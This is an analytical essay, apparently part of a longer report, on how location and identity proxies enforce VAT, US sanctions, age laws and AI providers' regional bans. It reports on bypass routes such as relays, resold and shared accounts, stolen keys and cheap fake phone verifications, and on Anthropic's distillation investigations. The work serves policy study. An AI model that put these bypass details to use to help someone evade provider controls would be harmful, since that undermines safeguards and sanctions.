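Small sellers need only one piece of evidence, provided that it comes from someone other than the seller or the buyer, such as a bank. This rule applies if a seller's cross-border digital sales to consumers stay within €100,000 in the current and the previous year. A single piece of evidence is no more accurate for a small seller than for a large one, but legislators accepted it because obtaining two can be "extremely burdensome", as they explain in a recital to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

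Suppose a photographer who lives in Porto spends a week in Berlin. She buys two photo-editing subscriptions over the hotel Wi-Fi, each for €10 a month before tax. She buys one on her own laptop and pays from a Portuguese bank account. She buys the other on a phone borrowed from a German client and pays from an account at an online bank in Lithuania.

| Evidence | Bought on her laptop | Bought on the client's phone |
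|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Portugal | Portugal |
| Bank account | Portugal | Lithuania |
| IP address | Germany | Germany |
| SIM card | None | Germany |
| Two items agree on | Portugal | Germany |

For the first subscription, the seller can disregard the German IP address and charge Portuguese VAT of 23%, or €2.30 a month. For the second, the only two items that agree point to Germany. If the seller relies on them, it charges German VAT of 19%, so Germany receives €1.90 a month and Portugal loses the €2.30 it should have received.

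This mistake does little harm, because the two tax bills differ by 40 cents and some German travellers will cause the opposite error. The evidence rule gives the seller a defensible answer even when the buyer lives somewhere else.

Other presumptions rely less on facts about the customer. If the photographer buys access to a hotel lobby's Wi-Fi, the law presumes that she lives at that location. If she buys it on a train or ship travelling within the EU, the relevant country is the one where the journey began. A seller can rebut such a presumption with three pieces of evidence that agree on another country. A seller of digital services may also treat an EU customer as a private consumer until the customer supplies a VAT number, even if the seller has information to the contrary.

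These rules favour a predictable tax bill over an accurate description of the buyer. Sellers still may not simply choose the country with the lowest VAT rate, and tax authorities can override a presumption if they see signs of misuse or abuse by the seller. It makes sense to look for abuse by sellers because consumer prices usually include VAT, so a lower rate often benefits the seller more than the buyer.

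### IP data and US sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces economic sanctions, has taken action against several cryptocurrency companies that failed to use their IP records, which showed users in sanctioned places.

BitGo, a Californian company, provides digital wallets for storing and sending cryptocurrency. According to OFAC (2020), it processed 183 transactions, worth $9,127.79 in total or about $50 each, between March 2015 and December 2019 for people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria. BitGo paid $98,830 to settle the case, almost eleven times their total value.

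BitGo recorded users' IP addresses for login security but did not use them for sanctions compliance. Until April 2018, anyone could open an individual account with only a name and an email address. BitGo then began asking new customers for their country, but generally accepted the answer without checking it. OFAC concluded that the company "had reason to know" where the users were.

Crowell & Moring's *OFAC's First Enforcement Actions Against Digital Currency Service Providers* explains that BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants, screened the merchants but not their buyers, although it had the buyers' IP data. Buyers in sanctioned places paid merchants about $129,000 through the service, and BitPay could not rely on having checked the merchants.

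The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken checked IP addresses when customers opened accounts, but it did not block later transactions from addresses in sanctioned places. Some customers who had signed up outside Iran later appeared to trade from there. OFAC's case against Poloniex, another exchange, followed in 2023.

| Company and year of settlement | Settlement | Value of the transactions |
|---|---:|---:|
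| BitGo, 2020 | $98,830 | $9,128 |
| BitPay, 2021 | $507,375 | About $129,000 |
| Kraken, 2022 | $362,159 | About $1.7 million |
| Poloniex, 2023 | About $7.6 million | About $15.3 million |

The penalties depend on more than the amount of money involved. Kraken paid less than a quarter of the value of the transactions at issue, partly because it had reported the violations itself. OFAC also considers how careful a company was, whether it cooperated and what it did afterwards.

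OFAC can penalise a company even if it did not know it was dealing with someone in a sanctioned place. BitGo faced a maximum penalty of $53 million. OFAC judged the case non-egregious, set a base penalty of $183,000, or $1,000 per transaction, and reduced it further because BitGo was small, cooperated and improved its controls. A company that takes reasonable care can therefore still break the law, but that care can greatly reduce the penalty.

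OFAC expects a compliance programme suited to the company's risks, with management support, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and training. For digital currency companies, it emphasises screening against sanctions lists and blocking IP addresses. BitGo's improvements included both, along with restrictions based on email addresses and a check of all existing users. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Recent OFAC Settlement Highlights Need to Consider IP Address Geolocation Data*, reads the case as showing that OFAC clearly expects companies to consider IP location when they assess where customers are.

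These sanctions restrict services to particular places, so an IP address is relevant evidence even though it does not prove location. If the photographer from Porto logged in to an American wallet service from Tehran, her billing address and bank would still support charging Portuguese VAT on a subscription, but the company would also have reason to think it was providing a service in Iran. The same signals lead to different decisions because the tax depends on where she lives, while the sanctions rule depends on where she receives the service.

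Location does not help enforce sanctions against named individuals, who may connect from anywhere. Companies instead compare their customers' details with a sanctions list, but a customer can evade this check by giving a false name unless the company has also done identity proofing.

### Why these mistakes are tolerable

The rules work best where mistakes average out. The regulator judges a payment provider by its fraud rate, so the provider can make thousands of wrong decisions in a quarter and stay below its ceiling. Recording the wrong country for VAT shifts a small amount of tax, and mistakes in the other direction offset some of it. This is less true of sanctions, where one large payment to a sanctioned organisation could matter more than thousands of small ones. BitGo's transactions averaged $50, so the case does not show that IP blocking would be enough where a single transaction could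 cause serious harm.

Imperfect proxies are also easier to accept when somebody can reverse a loss or put a price on it. Banks can refund card payments, and tax authorities can demand unpaid VAT. A company cannot undo a service that someone in Iran has already used, but OFAC can fine the company enough to make controls worth their cost. No penalty could make up for catastrophic misuse of a sensitive capability.

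Companies can also carry out these legal duties. A payment provider can calculate its fraud rate, a seller that charges VAT can keep two records for each sale, and a digital currency company can block IP addresses that a database places in Iran. An auditor can check all of this without identifying any customer.

This arrangement can encourage companies to avoid serving sanctioned users without taking much care to avoid refusing legitimate ones. OFAC's settlements penalise companies for serving people in Crimea, but not for refusing people who live nearby. Since IP databases often misplace users within a country, a block on Crimea will probably stop some people outside it. Merchants lose sales when they refuse honest buyers, but a company may hardly notice losing a few customers near a sanctioned region.

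### Evasion that leaves no record

BitGo's 183 transactions came from users whose IP addresses revealed their location. That count leaves out anyone in Iran who used a relay in Germany. The settlement shows that BitGo could have used IP data to block these 183 transactions, but it doesn't estimate how many other users hid their location.

Suppose 1,000 people in sanctioned places use a wallet service, 800 of them through relays that hide their location. The company's location records include only the other 200. If the company blocks those users' IP addresses, the number in its records falls to zero whether all 200 give up or all switch to relays. The block removes a fifth of the prohibited users in the first case and none in the second.

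Payment records are better because victims have a reason to complain, but they have gaps. Thirteen countries reported no direct debit fraud in 2024. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be because customers can get a refund within eight weeks without the provider having to investigate whether there was fraud. They also warn of incomplete and misclassified data, and regularly revise earlier figures. Providers classed 26% of remote card payments without strong authentication as outside the rules, and the EBA and ECB want to know whether the providers applied the rules correctly.

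For VAT, a seller who keeps two matching pieces of evidence of where the buyer lives normally has no reason to investigate further. If both are misleading, as they were for the subscription on the borrowed phone, the sale looks correct in the seller's accounts. To find the error, a tax authority would need to know where the buyer lived, which the rule doesn't require the seller to know.

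## Studies of what false signals cost and how people respond to location blocks

Evasion that doesn't appear in a provider's own records can leave evidence elsewhere. Researchers have used the prices advertised for false accounts to estimate what it costs to fake a signal. They have also estimated how many people a location block stops by using papers and web browsing, since people who get around a block continue to do both.

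### The price of a phone verification

Before opening an account, many platforms text a code to a phone number and ask the user to type it in. A correct code shows that someone could read messages sent to that number, and a market now sells these verifications to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science* by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge, introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the market's daily prices for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries.

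According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a script collects suppliers' prices and stock, and the averages give more weight to verifications in larger supply. The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---:|
| Japan | $4.93 |
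| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |

Japan's price is about 60 times Russia's. The Cambridge team attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. If they are right, checking ID when people buy SIM cards makes the signal more expensive to fake wherever else it is used, though a comparison between countries cannot isolate the effect of the ID rules.

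Prices also move with demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp users can see which country a number comes from, so anyone who wants to influence an election there needs local numbers. A higher price may therefore reflect more demand for false accounts rather than better checks by the platform.

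A working account can cost more than the advertised price because some verification attempts fail. When the team tested verifications for US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. If every attempt cost the US average of $0.26, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first supplier and at most $0.29 from the second. Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the paper, considers the method sound, according to Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). WhatsApp told Reuters that it also screens users by technical and behavioural signals, and the price of a phone verification does not account for this screening.

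### What different adversaries could spend

In the model of strategic classification, a signal stops only people who would gain less than it costs to fake. The market price is an estimate of that cost, and its effect depends on how many accounts someone needs. The three adversaries here are invented, but the prices are COTSI's averages:

| Adversary | Accounts needed | Cost at the US price | Cost at the Japanese price |
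|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spammer | 10,000 | $2,600 | $49,300 |
| Card fraudster | 50 | $13 | $247 |
| Someone seeking one restricted capability | 1 | $0.26 | $4.93 |

A spammer who expects to earn $10,000 would profit at the US price and lose heavily at the Japanese one. For someone who needs a single account, the difference is less than $5. Making phone numbers more expensive works well against bulk abuse, but it has almost no effect on an adversary who needs to get in only once.

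Bulk accounts were cheap long before COTSI. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) monitored 27 merchants who sold false Twitter accounts. With Twitter's permission, they bought 121,027 accounts over ten months, typically at $40 per thousand, according to the RCMP, Canada's federal police. In the months when the merchants were active, they seem to have registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam, and they earned between $127,000 and $459,000. SC Magazine reported that Twitter then suspended more than 95% of the suspect accounts. A platform can find accounts like these because one merchant makes thousands of them, which is not true of an account prepared carefully for a single user.

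How long a false account lasts matters as much as its price. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence tests social media platforms every year. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) report that platforms had removed half of the identified false accounts after five weeks, compared with 13–20% in earlier rounds. They interpret higher prices as partly a sign of stronger efforts by the platform, but platforms with higher prices did not always remove more accounts. False accounts on X were among the cheapest, at about 1.3 euro cents each, yet X removed 82% of them, which raised the cost to roughly 7 cents per remaining account. On Instagram, accounts cost 0.8 cents and 22% disappeared, so each remaining account cost about 1 cent.

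Accounts with a history cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 listings and found median asking prices of $298 for Instagram accounts and $755 for TikTok accounts. These prices partly reflect the accounts' followers, so they overstate the price of a credible history alone. An organisation that values access at $50,000 could still easily afford such an account.

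### When one phone number serves several accounts

A defender who multiplies the price of a phone number by the number of accounts will overestimate what an adversary pays, because one number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, work out the size of this error. Let each number cost *K* and support up to *m* accounts, and let each account also have a cost *c* that it cannot share. The cost of *g* accounts is then

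separate numbers: *g*(*K* + *c*)

shared numbers: *K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose a phone number costs $1 and supports five accounts, and each account needs another 10 cents of work. A defender who assumes each account has its own number would estimate that 100 accounts cost $110. Sharing reduces this to 20 numbers and a total of $30, so the estimate is 3.7 times too high. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found that such estimates were between 1.6 and 4.3 times too high.

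Charging more for phone numbers is a clumsy remedy because honest users, who usually have a single account, pay the higher price too. Maleki and colleagues show that a strict enough limit on accounts per number removes the saving from reusing numbers without raising the cost for anyone with only one account. The same reasoning applies to IP addresses. In 2023 the anonymity network Tor raised its limit on relays per IP address from two to eight. In Maleki and colleagues' model, this cut the cost of one kind of attack by 8–72%, depending on the price of an address relative to a relay.

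COTSI's list of platforms includes OpenAI. But according to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company now requires phone verification only for a customer's first API key, and no longer for opening an account or using ChatGPT. The price of a fake phone verification therefore no longer matters for those two uses.

### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI did not offer it

Prices show what evasion costs, but neither they nor the sanctions cases show how many people do it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) studied this question in *Where there's a will there's a way* by looking for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific papers. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries, and early users needed an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. If these requirements had kept people out, papers from the excluded countries should have shown hardly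 any sign of ChatGPT use.

The researchers took abstracts that scientists had written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". They then applied the classifier to *preprints*, papers that authors post before a journal has accepted them, and estimated

*use* = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> · *without access* + *β*<sub>2</sub> · *subject* + *month* + *ε*

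Here *use* is 1 if the classifier detects ChatGPT and 0 if not, and *without access* is 1 if none of the authors had legal access. *β*<sub>1</sub> is the difference in detected ChatGPT use between papers from excluded and permitted countries, after allowing for subject and month. The table gives it in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Preprints | 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023 | 30 November 2022 to March 2024 |
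|---|---:|---:|
| Biology and medicine (bioRxiv and medRxiv) | 0.0 ± 1.8 | +7.9 ± 1.4 |
| Mainly computing, mathematics and physics (arXiv) | −2.1 ± 2.5 | +2.2 ± 1.6 |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 ± 2.2 | +2.2 ± 1.6 |

In August 2023, the classifier detected ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from permitted countries. Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science.

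The first column gives little support to their claim. They chose those ten weeks because ChatGPT had no major public rival then, but scientists had also barely started using it. The classifier also makes mistakes. Before ChatGPT's release, it flagged 4.45% of arXiv abstracts from permitted countries and 2.77% from excluded ones, and that 1.7-point gap could account for most of the apparent 2.1-point deficit.

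The second column is much more precise, but it could have other explanations. Some authors may have used another model, although Google's had similar geographic limits and the gap appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general Chinese public at the end of August 2023. Scientists in permitted countries may have used ChatGPT for code but not for their abstracts, which the classifier would miss. The researchers' prompts for creating training examples may also have been closer to how scientists use ChatGPT in some countries than in others.

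Higher demand is the most serious rival explanation. Scientists who have to publish in a foreign language gain more from ChatGPT than native speakers do, so use in China might have been even higher without the restriction. The researchers tested this by comparing Asian countries and found no sign of it. But more than 80% of the preprints from excluded countries came from China, so the test largely compares China with its neighbours, and Chinese scientists may have had other reasons to want the tool. OpenAI also excluded China from the start, so there is no earlier period of open access for comparison.

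The study therefore provides better evidence that some people got around the restriction than of how many it stopped. Even after adjusting for false alarms, it found signs of ChatGPT use in nearly a fifth of Chinese preprints. Bao and colleagues did not observe how the preprint authors got access, though they point to a market in accounts and relays. Their data end before July 2024, when OpenAI tightened its blocking of programmatic traffic from excluded countries, so the study does not test the stricter blocking.

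### Age checks on adult sites

US state laws on adult websites come closer to an experiment. Louisiana began requiring these sites to check visitors' ages in January 2023, and two dozen states followed over the next three years. In nearly all of these states, the largest site blocked every IP address in the state instead of checking ages. Some of its main competitors ignored the laws. Because the laws took effect at different times, researchers can compare states with a block to states that did not yet have one.

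Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied Google searches with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of other states that behaved like the state in question before its law. The weights *w* minimise

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*Y*<sub>1*t*</sub> − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*Y*<sub>*jt*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *Y*<sub>1*t*</sub> is search interest in the state in week *t* before the law, and *Y*<sub>*jt*</sub> is interest in comparison state *j*. For Louisiana's searches for the largest site, the mixture was 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% each of Maryland and Illinois, 13% Delaware and smaller shares of other states. The effect of the law is the gap that opens afterwards between the real state and the mixture. For all the states together, the researchers used a more flexible version of the method.

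Three months after the laws began, searches for the largest site were 51% lower than the comparison predicted. Searches for a large competitor that ignored the laws were 48.1% higher, and searches for "VPN", a common type of relay, were 23.6% higher. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), repeats the analysis with other reasonable choices of dates and methods, producing 800 estimates for each search term. At least 98% of the estimates for each site showed the expected change, a fall for the largest site and a rise for its competitor, but only 81% of those for "VPN" showed a rise. The exceptions all came from analyses that counted from the day a law passed instead of the day it took effect.

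In Louisiana alone, the rise in searches for relays was small and could easily have been chance. The largest site stayed open there, and the state's system could confirm that a visitor was an adult without revealing who they were, so people had less reason to hide their location. Louisiana is only one state, but the result suggests that people's response depends on what a block requires of them as well as how much they want to get in.

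People who search for a relay may not go on to use one. Google also assigns searches to states by IP address, so it counts a search made from Texas through an Ohio relay as an Ohio search. Some of the 51% fall may therefore come from people in Texas who kept searching through relays.

### Where 100 hours went

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided this problem by using browsing records from about 555,000 devices whose owners had agreed to tracking by Comscore, a market research company. Comscore records each device's home area separately from its IP address, so a Texan who uses a relay is still counted in Texas.

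The study uses *difference-in-differences*, which in its simplest form is

effect = (after − before in blocked states) − (after − before in other states)

Subtracting the second change removes the effects of nationwide events, such as a holiday. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the block. In earlier weeks, their time on the largest site differed by only about 0.05 minutes a week per device relative to the month before the block. Four to eight weeks after the block, time on the site had fallen by 0.76 minutes, or 54%.

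Brown and colleagues then traced what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites:

| Response | Hours |
|---|---:|
| Already on sites that ignored the laws | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, apparently through relays | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Of the 50 hours that the restrictions could affect, 30 continued on the restricted sites, 10 moved elsewhere and 10 stopped. Measuring only the time the restricted sites lost would have given a reduction of 20 hours, twice the actual figure.

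The 30 hours are inferred, because Comscore does not record whether a device uses a relay. Some of that time may come from people who read the notice announcing the block, passed a legal age check on another site, or lived in a different state from the one on file. When the researchers kept only devices whose state they knew more reliably, traffic on the largest site fell by about 60% instead of 54%, so devices assigned to the wrong state may explain part of the remaining traffic. They think the other errors are small.

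The panel contains no devices owned by minors, the people the laws were meant to protect, and it misses private browsing. Adults aged 18 to 24 seemed to use relays more and stop less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also get round the blocks. But on desktop computers, the reduction was larger in households with children, which suggests the opposite.

Two other working papers that Brown and colleagues cite also found a shift towards sites that ignored the laws, and one of them found an overall drop in visits.

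### Casual and determined users

These results fit the view that blocks discourage casual users. People gave up a fifth of the affected time on adult sites, even though a relay is cheap and unblocked competitors were easy to reach. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy that similarly suggests bans make access difficult enough to deter casual users, if not professionals.

The findings also fit the view that blocks mostly divert determined users. People still spent three-fifths of the affected time on the same sites, and ChatGPT spread among scientists in China despite being blocked there. The two views are compatible, and how much a block achieves depends on which users a provider needs to stop.

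None of the studies measured how much each person valued access, so calling those who stopped "casual" is an interpretation. Some may have objected to showing identification or not known how to use a relay. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of 154 adult websites in Europe, found one that appeared to detect relays and two that checked age wherever the visitor seemed to be. If enforcement on American sites was similarly weak, a provider that looked for relays might stop a larger share of people than these estimates imply.

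Someone who cannot find a substitute model with the same capability may give up or try harder to get round the block. The adult-site figures do not show which is more likely, because half of the original time was spent on sites that never blocked anyone.

### Why a well-funded adversary would not show up

The studies observed bulk buyers in open markets, scientists who post preprints, people who search with Google, and adults who let Comscore record their browsing. An intelligence officer may belong to none of these groups, since she has no reason to install Comscore's software or publish what she does with a model. Dek notes that state actors often rely on their own infrastructure, which makes them hard to see in COTSI's prices, although he suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller sellers.

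Even if such people were in the data, an average would not reveal how the block affected them. Suppose 10,000 people in a blocked country want to use an AI model, and ten of them are dangerous. If the block stops 40% of the other 9,990 and none of the ten, total use falls by 39.96%. If it also stops all ten, total use falls by 40.06%. That difference of a tenth of a percentage point matters a great deal to the provider, but it is far smaller than the margins of error in the ChatGPT study.

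The price studies support a firmer conclusion about such an adversary. An intelligence service can buy whatever a spammer can buy, so it would have to pay at most about the open-market price for the same signal, whether or not it uses the market. COTSI covers only phone verifications, so this limit does not include the price of a matching payment card, IP address and device.

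## What AI providers and investigators found behind regional bans

AI providers can see some of the well-funded users that price surveys and browsing panels miss, because every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's systems or a cloud partner's. In 2026, Anthropic published figures on Chinese companies that had used its Claude models despite a regional ban. Journalists, security firms and US agencies then described the resale market that helped those companies get access.

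Anthropic itself bans the sale of Claude access in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. Qian explained in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* in May 2026 that a new customer needs a phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching billing address. According to her 2025 article, *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, China's government had explicitly banned only ChatGPT among the American models.

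### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models, but the leading American providers forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. It says they together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and an answer.

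| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods and synchronised timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

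The average is about 690 exchanges per account, which a programmer with an AI coding assistant could reach in ordinary work. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

The laboratories bought access from commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic does not say how many of these accounts are among the 24,000, so adding the two figures could count many accounts twice.

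### Attribution after the fact

Proxy signals later helped Anthropic work out who was behind these accounts, though they had not kept the accounts out. Anthropic compared IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata (the technical information that accompanies a request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms.

Investigators have much more evidence than a provider has at sign-up, when an account has one IP address, one card and no history. After several months, the provider can compare thousands of accounts and millions of requests, and a card that was uninformative when the first account opened can link it to fifty others.

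The base rate also changes. Among 10 million accounts, the earlier detector, with its 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, was almost always wrong when it flagged someone. Suppose investigators have already found a group of accounts that are collecting training data together, and they see a one-in-five chance that a particular laboratory runs it. A clue with the same error rates that points to this laboratory raises the probability to

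0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 96%

Attribution usually comes too late to prevent the use. MiniMax's campaign is the only one that Anthropic reports detecting before the laboratory released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Closing the accounts could not recover the answers MiniMax had already collected.

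Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in the attributions, but outsiders cannot check them because it does not publish the metadata or specify which fields it used. The method is also more likely to identify careless adversaries. A laboratory whose requests contained nothing that pointed to its staff might have escaped attribution and so be missing from Anthropic's list.

### Larger campaigns later in the year

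In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That is about 640,000 a day. By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report.

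The rise from 16 million to 151 million does not measure growth, because the figures cover different companies and periods, the Alibaba operation may include the exchanges reported in June, and Anthropic had been improving its detection.

ClawBeat also mentions stolen payment cards and illegally obtained access keys. If someone uses a stolen key, the provider sees the account of a real customer who may have passed every check honestly.

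Three US agencies repeated the accusation in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six firms, including the three from February. The agencies consider it likely that the Chinese government knew. The advisory dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used. Those models came out in August and September 2025, so the dates and the list cannot both be right. This error is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though it does not refute the accusation.

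### What a provider sees of a reseller's customer

Suppose a reseller rents a server in Singapore and opens 30 accounts, which he pays for with his own Singaporean card. He has 600 customers, most of them in China. One is a student in Shanghai, and another works for a military contractor. The provider's records look like this:

| Signal | What the provider records | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
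| IP address | A server in Singapore | The reseller |
| Payment card | Valid, issued in Singapore, address matches | The reseller |
| Email and phone | Both work | The reseller |
| Device | The software on the relay | The reseller |
| Volume and timing | A busy account, active at most hours | Many customers together |
| Text of the request | A question about some code | The actual user |

Everything in the first four rows is true. The server is in Singapore, and the card belongs to the man who pays the bill. The provider goes wrong when it infers the actual user's location from these facts.

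Combining the signals does not help either. All 600 customers share the reseller's address, card, email and phone, so even together these signals do not change the odds that any particular one of them is permitted. The provider may well discover that the account holder is a reseller, and can then refuse all 600 customers at once, but it still cannot tell the student from the contractor.

Relays can also distort a provider's statistics. Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026, and hints that relays are the reason. Singapore also has many technology firms, so relays may explain only part of the high use.

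The text of the request does come from the actual user. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that relays can disguise identity, location and patterns of use but must pass on the prompt, because the model has to answer it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation.

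Detecting such a pattern requires seeing enough of the requests. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. CNAS adds that Amazon promises its customers not to share their inputs with model developers. If a campaign uses several providers, each sees only a fragment of it. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) mentions reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services.

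The three US agencies therefore advise AI companies to compare activity with one another and with cloud platforms. They also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Both are signs that several people share an account. These signs can reveal a reseller but don't identify its customers.

### Counting the relays

News reports in September 2026 gave different sizes for the network of relays because they used figures from different stages of one investigation by the security company Team Cymru. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the number later grew to more than 80,000, according to Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, used the earlier figure.

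The smaller figure is more reliable because it covers a definite period and is broken down by software and host. The larger figure has no stated period, and because resellers often replace their servers, it may include many that had already shut down.

Neither figure measures the number of users, because one relay may serve a single programmer or several thousand people. Some relays may also be unrelated to regional bans. Cimpanu notes that companies commonly use the same kind of server to store repeated AI queries and reduce costs.

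The evidence about traffic covers far fewer machines. Team Cymru analysed a sample of 100 relays and found that they forwarded traffic mostly from China to Western AI services. In a cluster hosted in the United States, it found more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connecting to 304 relays. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven. Chinese carriers may put many subscribers behind one address, so the addresses could represent far more than 4,000 people.

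Seventeen relays connected directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4 gigabytes. Markovic reports that this imbalance could fit large-scale automated querying, but the researchers could not confirm distillation because they could not read the requests. Coding assistants can produce a similar imbalance because they may repeatedly send long files and receive short corrections.

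Blocking the relays would be laborious because the 10,867 relays were spread across 457 networks, and the largest host had only about 11% of the relays. Team Cymru gave the addresses to the affected AI providers, which can now block them. But CNAS argues that resellers replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a blocklist, and that the same hosts carry legitimate business traffic.

The scan may also have missed many relays. More than 99% of the first 10,867 ran one of two related programs, but CNAS describes two other programs as widely used in this market. If Team Cymru recognised relays by their software, relays running other software would not appear in its count.

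### The resale market

The resellers work fairly openly. In October 2026, The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with what seems to be the same building and links to that article, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. Feldman adds that resellers advertise on public platforms and accept yuan. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes rapid growth, but it relays another report.

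CNAS reports that the largest Claude reseller on Chinese online marketplaces had completed more than 50,000 transactions by June. One relay company listed the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses.

Most accounts of the buyers describe people with everyday reasons to use Claude. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers, independent developers and hobbyists. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian writes that she can still use Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore without triggering an identity check.

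She argues that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat relays as something a few laboratories designed for distillation. In her account, those laboratories are a small part of the market. Anthropic partly agrees, since it also calls the relays commercial services and mentions unrelated customers. But if she is right, most of the 20,000 accounts in the reseller network may have served people who wanted help with their code.

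### Cheaper than the official price

Qian and Uren both report prices 70–90% below Anthropic's own. A customer whose use would officially cost $100 therefore pays between $10 and $30, and saves money by getting around the ban. This undermines an assumption behind the use of proxy signals, namely that faking them costs the user something.

Resellers can charge so little partly because they abuse promotional offers and divide flat-rate subscriptions among several people. Some also cheat their customers by supplying a different model from the one advertised. Qian cites a study by Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center that audited 17 relay services and often found such substitutions. What resellers sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the real model. Some customers who think they have evaded a regional ban are therefore using a model that the ban doesn't cover.

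A reseller may also sell the conversations that pass through its server. In May, Qian considered this unverified, but by September, according to ClawBeat, Anthropic was accusing laboratories of buying transcripts from resellers. A laboratory that does this needs no account with Anthropic, so even a perfect identity check on account holders would miss it.

### Payments

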